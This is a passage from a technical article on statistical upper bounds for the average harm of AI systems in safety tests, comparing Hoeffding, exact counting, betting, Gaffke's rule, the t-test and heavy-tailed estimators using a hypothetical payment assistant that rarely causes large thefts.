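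The zero-failure bound gives a much better result from the same data, with the same confidence level and assumption about M. After 10,000 clean sessions, the harm rate is at most about 1 in 3,300. No harm costs more than M, so the average loss is at most M times the harm rate, or about $300. Counting would also reach a bound of $20 much sooner. With a test of about 1.3 million sessions that allows up to 17 thefts, this assistant would have a 90% chance of reaching it.

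The gap between the methods widens as harms get rarer. Showing that a harm rate is below p takes about 1.5/p² sessions without a harm using Hoeffding's inequality, and about 3/p using the exact count. For a rate of one in a million, that is 1.5 trillion sessions versus 3 million, or about 47,000 years versus 35 days at one session per second.

The $12,200 bound is vacuous for two reasons. Most of the excess, from $12,200 to $300, comes from the inequality, and the rest, from $300 to $10, comes from having too little data. For outcomes that either happen or don't, *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval, so a developer who is only counting harms has no statistical reason to use Hoeffding's.

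The formula is popular largely because it is simple. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, point out that Hoeffding's own paper contains a sharper inequality than the one now named after him. Applied to a clean test, the sharper version gives (1 − U/M)^n = δ, which yields the same $300 bound as before.

### Using the spread of the losses

Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities replace the coin toss's variance with the system's own variance V. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give this form for losses between 0 and 1, here rescaled to M:

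U = X̄ + √(2V ln(1/δ)/n) + M ln(1/δ)/(3n).

M now appears only in the last term, where it is divided by n instead of the square root of n. With the payment assistant's true variance, the bound after a clean test is about $177, lower than the $300 from counting. But the developer can't claim this bound, because it requires knowing the variance. When every harm costs exactly M, anyone who knows the variance can work out the harm rate, which the test was meant to measure.

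A developer who doesn't know the variance can still bound it, because the variance of losses between 0 and M is at most Mμ, where μ is the average loss. Substituting Mμ for V and solving for μ gives an upper bound of about $790.

Maurer and Pontil instead estimate the variance from the test itself. Their *empirical Bernstein bound* is

U = X̄ + √(2V̂ ln(2/δ)/n) + 7M ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V̂ is the sample variance. The test may show too low a variance as well as too low an average, so they split δ between the two errors, which changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ). The last term is seven times larger than in Bernstein's formula, apart from this change, and six sevenths of it is an allowance for an underestimated variance. After a clean test V̂ is zero, only the last term is left, and the bound is about $860.

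That is 14 times tighter than Hoeffding's bound but still nearly three times looser than counting. After a clean test of 51 sessions or fewer, it is looser than both.

### Betting against a high average

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas derive their bounds from a betting game. To test whether the average loss could be m, a hypothetical gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each session that the loss will be lower than m. If the average is m, the odds are fair, so the gambler can't expect to gain, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The developer rules out m if the capital reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at 95% confidence. The gambler plays a separate game for every possible m, and the upper bound is the highest m that isn't ruled out.

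With losses scaled so that M = 1, a loss of X multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(X − m).

To bet on low losses, the gambler picks a negative λ, which may depend on earlier sessions but not on the coming one. The lowest value allowed is −1/(1 − m), because anything lower could leave the gambler in debt.

At that limit, each clean session multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − m). After n clean sessions the capital reaches 1/δ when (1 − m)^n = δ, so this gambler also gets a bound of $300 for the payment assistant. But one theft of $1,000,000 would wipe out the capital, and the gambler could then rule out nothing more. If the theft came after ten clean sessions, the bound would stay at about $260,000 however long the test went on. A gambler who always stakes half as much gets a bound of $600 after a clean test and $740 after one theft. The e-value score described earlier, which halves after every harm,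 is a bet of this kind.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust the stakes to the losses seen so far. In their simulations, the resulting intervals are much narrower than Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein intervals. A version of the method stays valid no matter when the tester stops. It also doesn't require full independence, as long as the expected loss in each session, given all the earlier ones, is still μ.

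For tests of a fixed length, the developer doesn't have to choose a stake in advance. *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026) gives a closed formula, called SymPol, for a valid interval. The interval's upper limit is $300 after a test with no thefts and about $570 after a test with one.

### Bounds designed for small samples

*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) uses a different approach. Thomas is also the lead author of the Seldonian framework, whose safety tests need bounds like these.

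Their method is easiest to follow for a clean test. Some share of all the sessions the assistant could have would produce a loss no larger than the worst in the test. In the least favourable case, that share behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. With 10,000 test sessions, it is above 99.97% with 95% probability. The test gives no information about the remaining 0.03%, so the method assigns each of those sessions a loss of M, which gives a bound of $300 on the average loss. When the test contains losses of several sizes, the method makes a similar allowance at each observed loss. It also considers all the other test results that rank as no worse than the actual one, and uses the least favourable.

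Phan and colleagues prove that this bound has its stated coverage for every sample size and every distribution within the known range. One version is also never looser than Hoeffding's bound at confidence levels of 50% or more. It requires more computation, because an optimisation problem must be solved for each of thousands of simulated draws, but this takes only a few seconds for 50 sessions.

Norbert Gaffke proposed a simpler rule in 2005, and Learned-Miller and Thomas independently rediscovered it in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019). The developer adds one imaginary session with a loss of M to the n real ones. A computer then averages the n + 1 losses many times, each time using a new set of random weights, with all sets that sum to 1 equally likely. The bound is the value that 95% of these averages stay below.

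For two decades nobody could prove that Gaffke's rule was valid. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vlassis and Thomas have now proved it. When every loss is either 0 or M, the rule gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. When harms vary in size, it gives a tighter bound than counting does. Suppose the 10,000 sessions include one loss of $10,000. Counting treats it as a harm that might have cost $1,000,000, which raises the bound from $300 to $470, while Gaffke's bound rises by about one dollar.

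The table compares the methods at 95% confidence for 10,000 sessions in which every harm costs $1,000,000.

| Method | Clean test | One harm | Ten harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test average | $0 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Hoeffding | $12,200 | $12,300 | $13,200 |
| Empirical Bernstein | $860 | $1,230 | $2,720 |
| Betting half the maximum stake | $600 | $740 | $1,980 |
| Gaffke, same as counting | $300 | $470 | $1,700 |

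The choice of interval also matters for small evaluations, such as a panel of experts rating 30 transcripts. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared nine intervals on outcomes with three possible scores, in samples of 5, 10 and 30. Gaffke's was the narrowest of those that kept their stated coverage, 17% to 20% narrower than the betting interval. With 30 ratings, its average width was 27% of the scale, against 47% for Hoeffding's and 85% for the empirical Bernstein interval. With 5 or 10 ratings, the empirical Bernstein interval spanned the whole scale. Abraham also found a way to compute Gaffke's interval in under a millisecond for a sample of any size, so there is now little practical reason to use a looser formula.

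With enough data, this kind of guarantee sacrifices almost no precision. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, constructed an interval that is valid at every sample size and loses negligible precision in large samples. Ming and colleagues show that Gaffke's interval likewise becomes as narrow as the usual normal-based interval. For rare harms, however, a sample is large in this sense only if it contains many harms. The payment assistant's test does not qualify, because its 10,000 sessions are expected to contain only 0.1 thefts.

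### Why a clean test cannot give less than about 3M/n

Gaffke's bound, counting, SymPol and the boldest gambler all give a bound of $300 after a clean test. A small example from Learned-Miller and Thomas explains why none gives a lower one. Suppose a system does the worst possible harm, M, in half of its sessions and no harm in the rest, so its average harm is M/2. Four sessions in a row will be harmless with probability 0.5^4, or 6.25%. A 95% bound may fail in at most 5% of tests, so after four harmless sessions it has to be at least M/2.

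The same argument applies to a test of 10,000 sessions. Suppose payment assistant A never harms anyone, while payment assistant B loses $1,000,000 in one session out of 3,340, an average of about $299 a session. B has a slightly more than 5% chance of completing the test without a loss. Either assistant would then have a record of 10,000 zeros, so a rule that uses only the losses must give both the same bound. If that bound were below $299, it would be wrong about B in more than 5% of tests. Every such rule that is valid at 95% confidence must therefore give a bound of at least about $299 after a test with no losses, even for A.

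In general, the floor after a clean test is

M(1 − δ^(1/n)) ≈ M ln(1/δ)/n,

or about 3M/n at 95% confidence. A general result of Ming and colleagues implies that no valid rule can go below it without adding randomness of its own. With a random number, a rule can report less than $300 after some clean tests and keep its coverage. The average report would be about $205, and one clean test in 20 would produce a bound of $0. It is hard to imagine a regulator accepting a certificate that depends on such a draw.

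The floor becomes very high when the possible harm is catastrophic. If an agent could cause $10 billion of damage in one session, a million clean sessions can't bring the bound below about $30,000 a session. Getting it down to $10 would take 3 billion clean sessions. These figures already assume the best formula, so to lower the bound, the developer needs more data or a good reason to use a smaller M.

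### Where the maximum comes from

M is easiest to defend when something outside the model enforces it. If a bank blocks transfers above $1,000,000, that amount can serve as M only if the limit applies to the whole session. If an assistant can make ten transfers of $1,000,000 in one session, M is $10,000,000 and the bound after a clean test is $3,000. The limit also has to cover everything the developer counts as harm. If a theft can bankrupt a firm and put its staff out of work, the loss can exceed the amount transferred.

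Suppose 1% of sessions involve accounts with a $1,000,000 limit, and the rest involve accounts with a $10,000 limit. The general form of the inequality, given in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, allows each session its own range. If the test has the same mix of accounts, Hoeffding's margin falls from $12,200 to about $1,230. The best possible bound stays near $300, however, because only 100 of the 10,000 test sessions involve the large accounts, and a serious fault could be confined to those. If the developer instead runs half of the sessions on large accounts and weights the results accordingly, a clean test bounds the average at about $6.

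A developer who is unsure of M can safely choose a high figure, because Phan and colleagues prove that assuming too wide a range can only loosen their bound. After a clean test, the bound is proportional to the assumed value of M.

Guessing the maximum harm too low makes the bound invalid. If the true maximum is c times the assumed one, the chance that a test is clean and a 95% bound at the floor is too low can reach 0.05^(1/c). That is 22% if the true maximum is twice the guess, 74% if it is ten times the guess and 97% if it is a hundred times. For example, a developer who believes the payment limit is $100,000 will report a bound of $30 per session after 10,000 clean sessions. If the limit is really $1,000,000 and one session in 20,000 loses that amount, the average loss is $50 per session. The test will still be clean 61% of the time, and the developer will then report the $30 bound with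 no evidence from the test that it is wrong.

A scoring rule can fix the maximum harm, M. To compare the harmlessness of two models' answers, Chittepu and colleagues had a language model score each answer from 0 to 10. If a safety test measured harm as the number of points an answer falls short of 10, M would be 10. If every answer scored 10 on their 4,000 test items, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the average shortfall at 0.17 points with 90% confidence. Bounding the fraction of answers that fall short, then multiplying by M, would lower that bound to 0.006 points.

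These would be valid bounds on the score, but we could learn little from them about catastrophic harm, because no answer can lose more than 10 points. If one answer in 100,000 led to a disaster, it would add at most 0.0001 points to the average loss. The cap removes the statistical problem by assigning a disaster the same loss as any other answer that scores zero.

*Clipping* has the same effect on losses in dollars. The developer chooses a threshold c and records every larger loss as c. If the payment assistant's developer clips losses at $10,000, the bound after a clean test falls to $3. This is a valid bound on the average clipped loss, which is $0.10, but not on the average actual loss, which is $10. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10,000 per incident could use the $3 bound, but the firms that lose the other $990,000 could not.

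Clipping lowers the average loss more when the tail is heavier. For example, suppose the Pareto losses introduced earlier, which have a minimum of $1,000, are clipped at $100,000. With a tail index of 1.5, clipping affects one loss in 1,000 and removes 7% of the average. With an index of 1.1, which gives a heavier tail, it affects about six losses in 1,000 and removes 57%.

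## Why the t-test can report safety that is not there

The bounds discussed so far all need a maximum loss, and many developers cannot justify one. Student's t-test needs no maximum and usually gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality, so Chittepu and colleagues could use it on cost scores in HC-RLHF. But when harm is rare, the t-test usually gives a bound that is too low.

### The bound and its assumption

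The upper bound has the form used in HC-RLHF's safety test:

U = X̄ + t·s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the n losses. For 95% confidence and 10,000 sessions, t is 1.645.

The bound assumes that the test average follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Phan and colleagues point out that this is never exactly true in a finite test unless the losses themselves are normal. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, under which the average of independent losses with finite variance gets closer to a normal distribution as the test gets longer. But the theorem doesn't give the test length needed for the approximation to be good enough.

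The t-test works well when harms are frequent and moderate in size. Suppose a billing assistant overcharges customers by $50 in 5% of sessions and does no other harm. A typical test of 10,000 sessions contains 500 such errors, so the average overcharge per session is $2.50 and the standard deviation is about $10.90. The t-test adds a margin of $0.18, while Hoeffding's inequality adds $0.61 and would need about 117,000 sessions to reduce that to $0.18. Most practitioners chose the t-test from the options they thought they had, which Learned-Miller and Thomas describe as methods with no guarantee, methods with unrealistic assumptions, valid methods too weak to be informative, or no interval at all.

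### A bound of $0

When every loss in a test of the payment assistant is $0, the average and standard deviation are both $0, so the t-test gives a bound of $0 at any confidence level.

This happens in 90.5% of tests. If the test of 10,000 sessions contains one theft, the bound is about $260, which is above the true average of $10. The nominal 95% bound therefore covers the true average in 9.5% of tests, the same as reporting the test average with no margin. A company that releases the assistant whenever the bound is below $5 would release it nine times out of ten.

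The t-test relies on the test average being close to normally distributed, and here it is far from normal. The average has a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of about $32, so if it were normal, 38% of tests would have a negative average. That is impossible because no session has a negative loss.

The missing theft lowers both the average and the estimated spread. If the developer had known the true standard deviation of the losses, about $3,160, a clean test would have given a correct bound of $52. But as with Bernstein's inequality, the developer doesn't know the true standard deviation.

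Coverage falls further when harms are rarer and larger. If the same $10 average came from a $10 million theft once in a million sessions, 99% of tests would contain no thefts and coverage would be 1%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the same collapse in tests of language models. ("CLT" stands for the central limit theorem.) On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some models' error bars had zero width because all their answers had the same score. In simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time. That shortfall looks mild because the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few were close to either end. Bowyer and colleagues consider these intervals appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but this advice is unsafe for rare harms, as the payment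 assistant's 10,000 sessions show.

A reviewer would probably question a bound of exactly $0. But if the payment assistant also makes the billing assistant's $50 errors, its true average loss is $12.50 a session, and the t-test gives a bound of about $2.68 in the 90.5% of tests without a theft. Nothing in the data from those tests looks wrong, since they include 500 recorded harms and a plausible standard deviation. The bound still covers the true average in only 9.5% of tests.

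### How skewness reduces coverage

A test with no thefts is the extreme case of a more general problem, which arises because losses are usually *skewed*, with many small values and a few large ones. Skewness, written γ, is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential one.

Hesterberg (2014) explains in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* why skewness makes upper bounds too low. A sample with few large losses has both a low average and a small standard deviation, so the margin added to the average is smallest when the average is furthest below the true mean. A sample with too many large losses gets an unnecessarily wide margin, but this doesn't compensate for the bounds that are too low in other samples.

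Hall (1988), in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, gives an expansion that measures the effect. For a one-sided upper bound, its leading terms are

coverage ≈ 1 − δ − γ(2z² + 1)φ(z)/(6√n),

where z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve there. At 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and the formula becomes

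coverage ≈ 0.95 − 0.11γ/√n.

For a harm that either happens or doesn't, with a small probability p and a fixed size, γ is about 1/√p. The payment assistant's skewness is therefore about 316. Substituting 1/√p for γ gives

coverage ≈ 0.95 − 0.11/√(np).

The size of the harm cancels out, leaving only np, the number of harms the developer should expect in the test. To keep the coverage within one percentage point of 95%, np must be about 120. The payment assistant would need 12 million sessions, or 139 days of testing at one session per second, and about 120 of those sessions would end in a theft. A test with no harms would need only one-fortieth as many sessions to rule out the same harm rate.

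This figure is only a rough guide because Hall's expansion assumes smooth data. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, notes that the underlying condition excludes counts and other values on an evenly spaced grid. The table compares the formula's estimate with the coverage calculated directly for the payment assistant.

| Sessions | Expected thefts | Coverage from the formula | Actual coverage |
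|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 60% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 84% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 89% | 80% |
| 1 million | 10 | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| 3 million | 30 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| 12 million | 120 | 94.0% | 93.7% |

The formula is far too optimistic when few thefts are expected. When more are expected, its coverage is about right on average but fluctuates because thefts come in whole numbers. Lengthening the test from 1 million to 1.01 million sessions lowers the coverage from 93.3% to 87.6%, because a test with six thefts gives a bound just above the true average at the shorter length and just below it at the longer one.

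Two-sided intervals look much better than this. Hall's paper has a table of two-sided errors that omits Student's t, and Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals*, supplies the missing entry. At 95% confidence, the difference between actual and stated coverage is approximately

2φ(1.96)(0.14κ − 2.12γ²)/n,

where κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. The error now depends on γ²/n instead of γ/√n. For a rare harm, κ is also about 1/p, and the error comes to about −0.23/(np). About 23 expected harms would then be enough to keep the two-sided coverage within one point of 95%.

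That lower requirement is misleading for a safety claim. The two-sided error is small because the main errors at the two ends cancel. According to the expansion, with 23 expected harms, the upper end of the interval falls below the true average in nearly 5% of tests instead of 2.5%, and the lower end falls above it in just over 1%. A regulator checking whether harm is below a limit relies only on the upper end. A developer could therefore truthfully report nearly 95% coverage and still overstate the reliability of the upper bound.

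### Rules for the sample size

Even for moderately skewed data, Hesterberg rejects the rule in many textbooks that a sample of 30 is large enough for the t-test. For exponentially distributed losses, it takes about 5,000 observations to bring the chance of missing the true mean on each side within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. By the same standard, the payment assistant would need about 114 million sessions.

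One of Hesterberg's examples uses 1,664 repair times from the telephone company Verizon. The upper end of a 95% t-interval for the mean repair time would fall below the true mean about 3.5% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. Reducing that excess from about 1 percentage point to 0.25 would take about 16 times as many repairs.

A better rule accounts for skewness. Owen's bootstrap paper cites Boos and Hughes-Oliver, who suggest that a two-sided 95% interval needs at least (5.66γ)² observations to reach 94% coverage, where γ is the skewness. It also cites Kohavi and colleagues, who found that some e-commerce data required at least 114,000 observations. For a rare harm of fixed size, the rule requires enough observations to expect about 32 harms, which is 3.2 million sessions for the payment assistant.

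The developer has to estimate the skewness γ from the same test. In the assistant with both kinds of harm, the true skewness is 316, but the billing errors alone have a skewness of about 4. If no theft occurs during the test, the developer will estimate that 550 sessions are enough and, having run 10,000, wrongly conclude that the t-test is safe to use.

### Wider margins and resampling

Multiplying the standard deviation by a larger number does not help when a sample has no positive cases, because its standard deviation is zero. The environmental software ProUCL offers an upper limit for skewed data, based on Chebyshev's inequality, that uses a multiplier of 4.36 at 95% confidence instead of 1.645. Wimbush, Gray and Ferson (2021), in *Singhing with Confidence*, tested this limit on yes-or-no data with a 20% rate and samples of five, and found that it covered the true rate only 67% of the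 time. All the misses came from samples with no positive cases, which occur with probability 0.8^5, or 33%.

The *bootstrap* estimates the variation from the data instead of using the normal table. A computer draws 10,000 sessions at random from the 10,000 in the test, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculates their average. It repeats this thousands of times. In the simplest version, the *percentile bootstrap*, the 95% upper bound is the value that 95% of these averages do not exceed.

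A resample can't contain an event that didn't occur in the test. After a clean test, every resample consists of 10,000 zeros, and the bound is $0 again. If the test contains billing errors but no theft, the resampled averages form a bell curve around $2.50. Hesterberg recommends looking at such plots to judge whether the central limit theorem is working, which is good advice when the sample includes the large losses. Here the sample contains no thefts, so the bell curve would give the developer false reassurance.

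A more refined version, the *bootstrap t*, calculates a t-statistic for each resample and uses those values instead of the standard t-table. In Hesterberg's simulations with exponential losses, it needed about 100 observations to bring the error rate on each side within 10% of the intended rate, while the ordinary t-test needed about 4,800. For rare harms, however, it is erratic. After a test with one theft, 37% of the resamples contain no theft, so their standard deviation is zero and their t-statistic is minus infinity, which makes the upper bound infinite. The bound is also infinite after two thefts, but drops to about $650 after three.

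Owen proposes a variant that gives every observation a small positive weight in each resample. This prevents infinite bounds, but the interval still shrinks to a point when all the observations are equal. Another popular version, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, gives shorter intervals than the bootstrap t, but Owen reports that their coverage in small samples is often far below the stated level.

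### Corrections and transformations

A developer can also correct the t-test for skewness directly. Hesterberg gives an adjusted interval whose upper limit is

X̄ + (s/√n)(t + γ̂(1 + 2t²)/(6√n)),

where γ̂ is the skewness of the sample. This gives a clear improvement when the sample reveals the skewness. With exponential losses, it needs about 220 observations to meet the standard that takes the ordinary t-test 4,800. After a clean test, s is zero and the correction disappears with it.

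The table shows what each method gives for the payment assistant after 10,000 sessions, at 95% confidence and without billing errors.

| Method | Clean test | One theft | Ten thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | $0 | $260 | $1,520 |
| Chebyshev limit | $0 | $540 | $2,380 |
| Percentile bootstrap | $0 | $300 | $1,500 |
| Bootstrap t | $0 | infinite | $1,710 |
| Skewness-adjusted t | $0 | $370 | $1,630 |
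| Counting harms | $300 | $470 | $1,700 |

After ten thefts, most methods roughly agree. After a clean test, only counting gives a bound above the true average, because it uses the $1,000,000 maximum as well as the data. The other five methods all have 9.5% coverage for this assistant.

Taking logarithms is a common way to make skewed data more symmetric, but it changes what the developer is estimating. A typical version replaces each loss x with ln(1 + x), averages the results and converts the average back to dollars. For the payment assistant, the true value of this quantity is about $0.00014 a session, whereas the true mean loss is $10. The logarithm shrinks a $1,000,000 theft to 13.8 before averaging, and converting the average back does not undo this. The transformation also leaves every zero unchanged, so a clean test still contains only zeros.

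For yes-or-no outcomes, a developer can replace the t-test rather than repair it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally plausible. After a test with no failures, the Bayesian upper limit is about 3/n, practically the same as the zero-failure bound.

The Wilson interval is less suitable for a safety claim. After a test with no observed harms, its one-sided 95% limit is 2.7/n, which is slightly too low for a valid bound, so its coverage can fall to about 93%. One-sided limits are generally harder to get right than two-sided ones, which *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) attributes to the skewness of the observed proportion.

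### When the t-test is reasonable

The t-test is a reasonable choice when losses have a limit, harms are frequent and the skewness is mild. The billing assistant meets these conditions if $50 is the most it can cost a customer. With 500 expected errors in the test, Hall's formula gives coverage of about 94.5%. Scores on a fixed scale often meet them too, unless only a handful of answers get low scores.

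Even then, the t-test has little advantage over the best valid methods. Its bound for the billing assistant is $2.68, and counting the errors exactly gives $2.69. If the harms varied in size, Gaffke's rule would perform similarly. The t-test is most useful in practice when a developer is confident that no loss is extreme but can't name a maximum. That confidence has to come from knowledge of how the system works, because a dangerous system would also usually produce a sample without extreme losses.

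### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can start by counting how often the most serious kind of harm appears in the test. The total number of harms is not enough, as the 500 billing errors show. If the most serious kind appears fewer than about 120 times, the t-test's stated confidence for that harm is doubtful, and if it never appears, the bound does not reflect the risk of it.

The next check is to change one session's loss to the worst plausible figure and recalculate the bound. For the assistant with both kinds of harm, adding one $1,000,000 theft raises the bound from $2.68 to about $270. In a test of the original payment assistant with 12 million sessions and 120 thefts, one more theft raises the bound only from $11.50 to $11.59. The reviewer has to take the size of the added loss from outside the test, such as from a payment limit or an insurance claim.

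In the billing example, the margin multiplied by the number of sessions is $0.18 × 10,000, or $1,800. A harm that occurs on average once in 10,000 sessions will be absent from 37% of tests of this length. If it costs much more than $1,800, the bound will be too low in most of the tests that miss it. A reviewer who can think of a realistic $50,000 failure therefore has grounds to reject the bound without further data.

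Finally, the reviewer can try the developer's method on invented systems whose average loss is known. Wimbush and colleagues simulate many samples from such a system, calculate the lowest confidence level at which each sample's limit would cover the true mean, and plot the results to show coverage at every level. They tested ProUCL's limit on yes-or-no data because they expected it to have particular difficulty with such data. A developer who has simulated only bell-shaped or mildly skewed losses has not tested the method on the harms most likely to make it fail.

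## When the largest possible harm is unknown

After a clean test, the best valid bound on the average loss is about 3M/n, which grows without limit as the largest possible loss M does. The t-test doesn't require knowing M, but its bound for the payment assistant is too low in nine tests out of ten. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no finite upper bound on the average loss has any guaranteed coverage without an assumption about how large or how spread out the losses can be.

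### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Suppose a rule computes an upper bound U from the losses in n sessions, and has 95% coverage for every distribution of losses with a finite average. The theorem implies that this rule must return an infinite bound in at least 95% of tests of any system, even an assistant that never harms anyone.

To prove this, take any system F and build a second system G that behaves the same way, except that one session in a million causes a loss of L dollars. The chance that a test of 10,000 sessions includes none of these is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000, or 99.0%. In those tests G produces the same data as F. But the added event raises the average loss by about L/1,000,000 dollars a session. If L is $1 trillion, the increase is $1 million a session, and a large enough L pushes it above any given amount.

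Now pick any amount B, and choose L so that G's average is above B. The rule has 95% coverage for G, so it can report less than B in at most 5% of G's tests:

Pr_G(U < B) ≤ 0.05.

But with probability 0.99 a test of G is simply a test of F, which means that

Pr_G(U < B) ≥ 0.99 × Pr_F(U < B).

Combining the two lines gives Pr_F(U < B) ≤ 0.05/0.99, or 5.05%. Making the added event rarer and L correspondingly larger brings the 0.99 arbitrarily close to 1, which lowers the limit to 5%. Because this holds for any B, the bound for F is finite in at most 5% of tests.

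The same construction shows that a rule that always returns a finite bound has a guaranteed coverage of zero, rather than 95%. Suppose the rule reports a bound below $50 in 99.9% of the tests of some system. If a copy of the system has a one-in-a-million event that raises its average loss to $51, the bound will be too low in at least 98.9% of the copy's tests. With a rarer event and a larger loss, the failure rate can get as close to 100% as one likes.

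Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, shows that the theorem also applies to testers who decide during the test when to stop. Another corollary is that no rule can derive from the data a reliable upper limit on the variance of the losses or on the largest possible loss. A textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), gives a version for two-sided intervals. If outcomes have no limit in either direction, a valid 95% interval for their mean must contain any given number at least 95% of the time.

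By the central limit theorem, the t-test becomes reliable for any one system whose losses have a finite variance as the test gets longer, but no single test length is enough for all such systems.

The theorem doesn't rule out lower bounds on the average loss, because losses can't fall below zero. Suppose that every theft costs at least $1,000,000, and that a test of 10,000 sessions contains one theft. The lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the theft rate is 1 in 195,000, so the average loss is at least $5 a session, however large a theft could be. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, extend this kind of calculation to non-negative losses of any size. They suggest it could be used to certify that average spending stays within a budget, but a lower bound can only show that spending exceeds the budget. Likewise, a developer who doesn't know the largest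 possible loss can prove that a system's average harm is high, but not that it is low.

### A Pareto example

A heavy tail naturally creates the same situation as the altered system in the proof. For example, a test might draw 10,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000 and a tail index of 1.1. The true average is $11,000. One loss in 10,000 exceeds $4.3 million, so the largest loss in the test will typically be around that size.

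The share of the average that comes from losses above x is (1,000/x)^(a − 1), where a is the tail index. The worst one in n losses contributes a share of n^(−(a − 1)/a), which is n^(−1/11) when a = 1.1. For n = 10,000, that share is 43%, and it comes from losses larger than any the tester is likely to see.

| Losses in the test | Typical size of the largest | Share of the average above it |
|---|---|---|
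| 10,000 | $4.3 million | 43% |
| 1 million | $285 million | 28% |
| 100 million | $19 billion | 19% |
| 100 billion | $10 trillion | 10% |

The test average is below the true average in about 91% of tests with 10,000 losses. It is typically near $7,000, which is $4,000 too low. Halving that shortfall would require about 2,000 times as many losses.

### Bounds from a known variance

A developer who can't name a maximum loss might still be able to bound the spread of the losses. If the losses have a known standard deviation σ, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the test average is within σ/√(nδ) of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any distribution, but the margin becomes very wide at high confidence because it grows as 1/√δ when δ shrinks.

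The *median-of-means* estimator reduces that cost. The developer splits the sessions into k equal blocks, averages the losses in each block, and takes the median of the k averages. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof that it works. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of n/k sessions lies within 2σ/√(n/k) of the true average with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off than that only if at least half of the blocks are. Each block has at most a one in four chance of being off, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to e^(−k/8). With k = 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, rounded up, the error is at most

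σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin now depends on the logarithm of 1/δ instead of 1/δ itself.

*Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2010) introduces an estimator that achieves a smaller margin by shrinking extreme losses instead of dividing the data. It passes each deviation X − θ through a function that grows only logarithmically, then chooses the θ at which the results sum to zero. The widest function it allows turns a positive deviation x into ln(1 + x/λ + x²/(2λ²)), where the developer sets λ from σ, n and the confidence level. A deviation of 100λ then counts as 8.5 instead of 100. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (van Parys and Zwart, 2026) explains that the resulting margin is about σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), which no estimator can improve on at high confidence in large samples.

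If the payment assistant's developer somehow knew that σ is $3,160, a clean test of 10,000 sessions would give these bounds:

| Method | 95% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test average with Chebyshev's margin | $141 | $31,600 |
| Median-of-means | $310 | $665 |
| Catoni's estimator | $77 | $166 |

Median-of-means is worse than the plain average at 95% confidence and becomes better only above about 99.4%. Developers sometimes need confidence that high, for example when they choose among many candidate models and have to divide δ among them.

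A developer who reports only the median-of-means estimate can also hide large harms that occurred in the test. At 95% confidence the method uses 24 blocks, so if the test contained 11 thefts of $1,000,000, at least 13 blocks would contain no theft and the estimate would still be $0. The guarantee still holds, because a system with that many thefts has a far larger σ and therefore a far wider margin.

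### A small error is not a known error

The developer can calculate a median-of-means estimate without knowing σ, but needs σ to calculate how wrong the estimate might be. This is easy to miss because research on heavy-tailed data typically shows that an estimator's error is small relative to σ. Van Parys and Zwart describe an estimator by Lee and Valiant that doesn't use σ and matches Catoni's margin, apart from a factor that approaches 1. But that margin still depends on σ, so the developer can't use it to bound harm when σ is unknown.

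Three assistants could each complete a test of 10,000 sessions without harm. The first never causes any. The second is the payment assistant. The third causes a loss of $10 billion once in a million sessions, so its average loss per session is $10,000 and its σ is $10 million. The median-of-means estimate is $0 for all three. With 95% confidence, its error is at most $0 for the first, $310 for the second and $979,000 for the third. Each bound is correct for its assistant, but the developer can't determine from the test data which one applies.

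Catoni (2009) states in *High confidence estimates of the mean of heavy-tailed real random variables* that an estimator can adapt to an unknown variance, but nobody can calculate a confidence interval from the data without a prior limit on the variance or a related quantity.

### Limits on kurtosis and on lower moments

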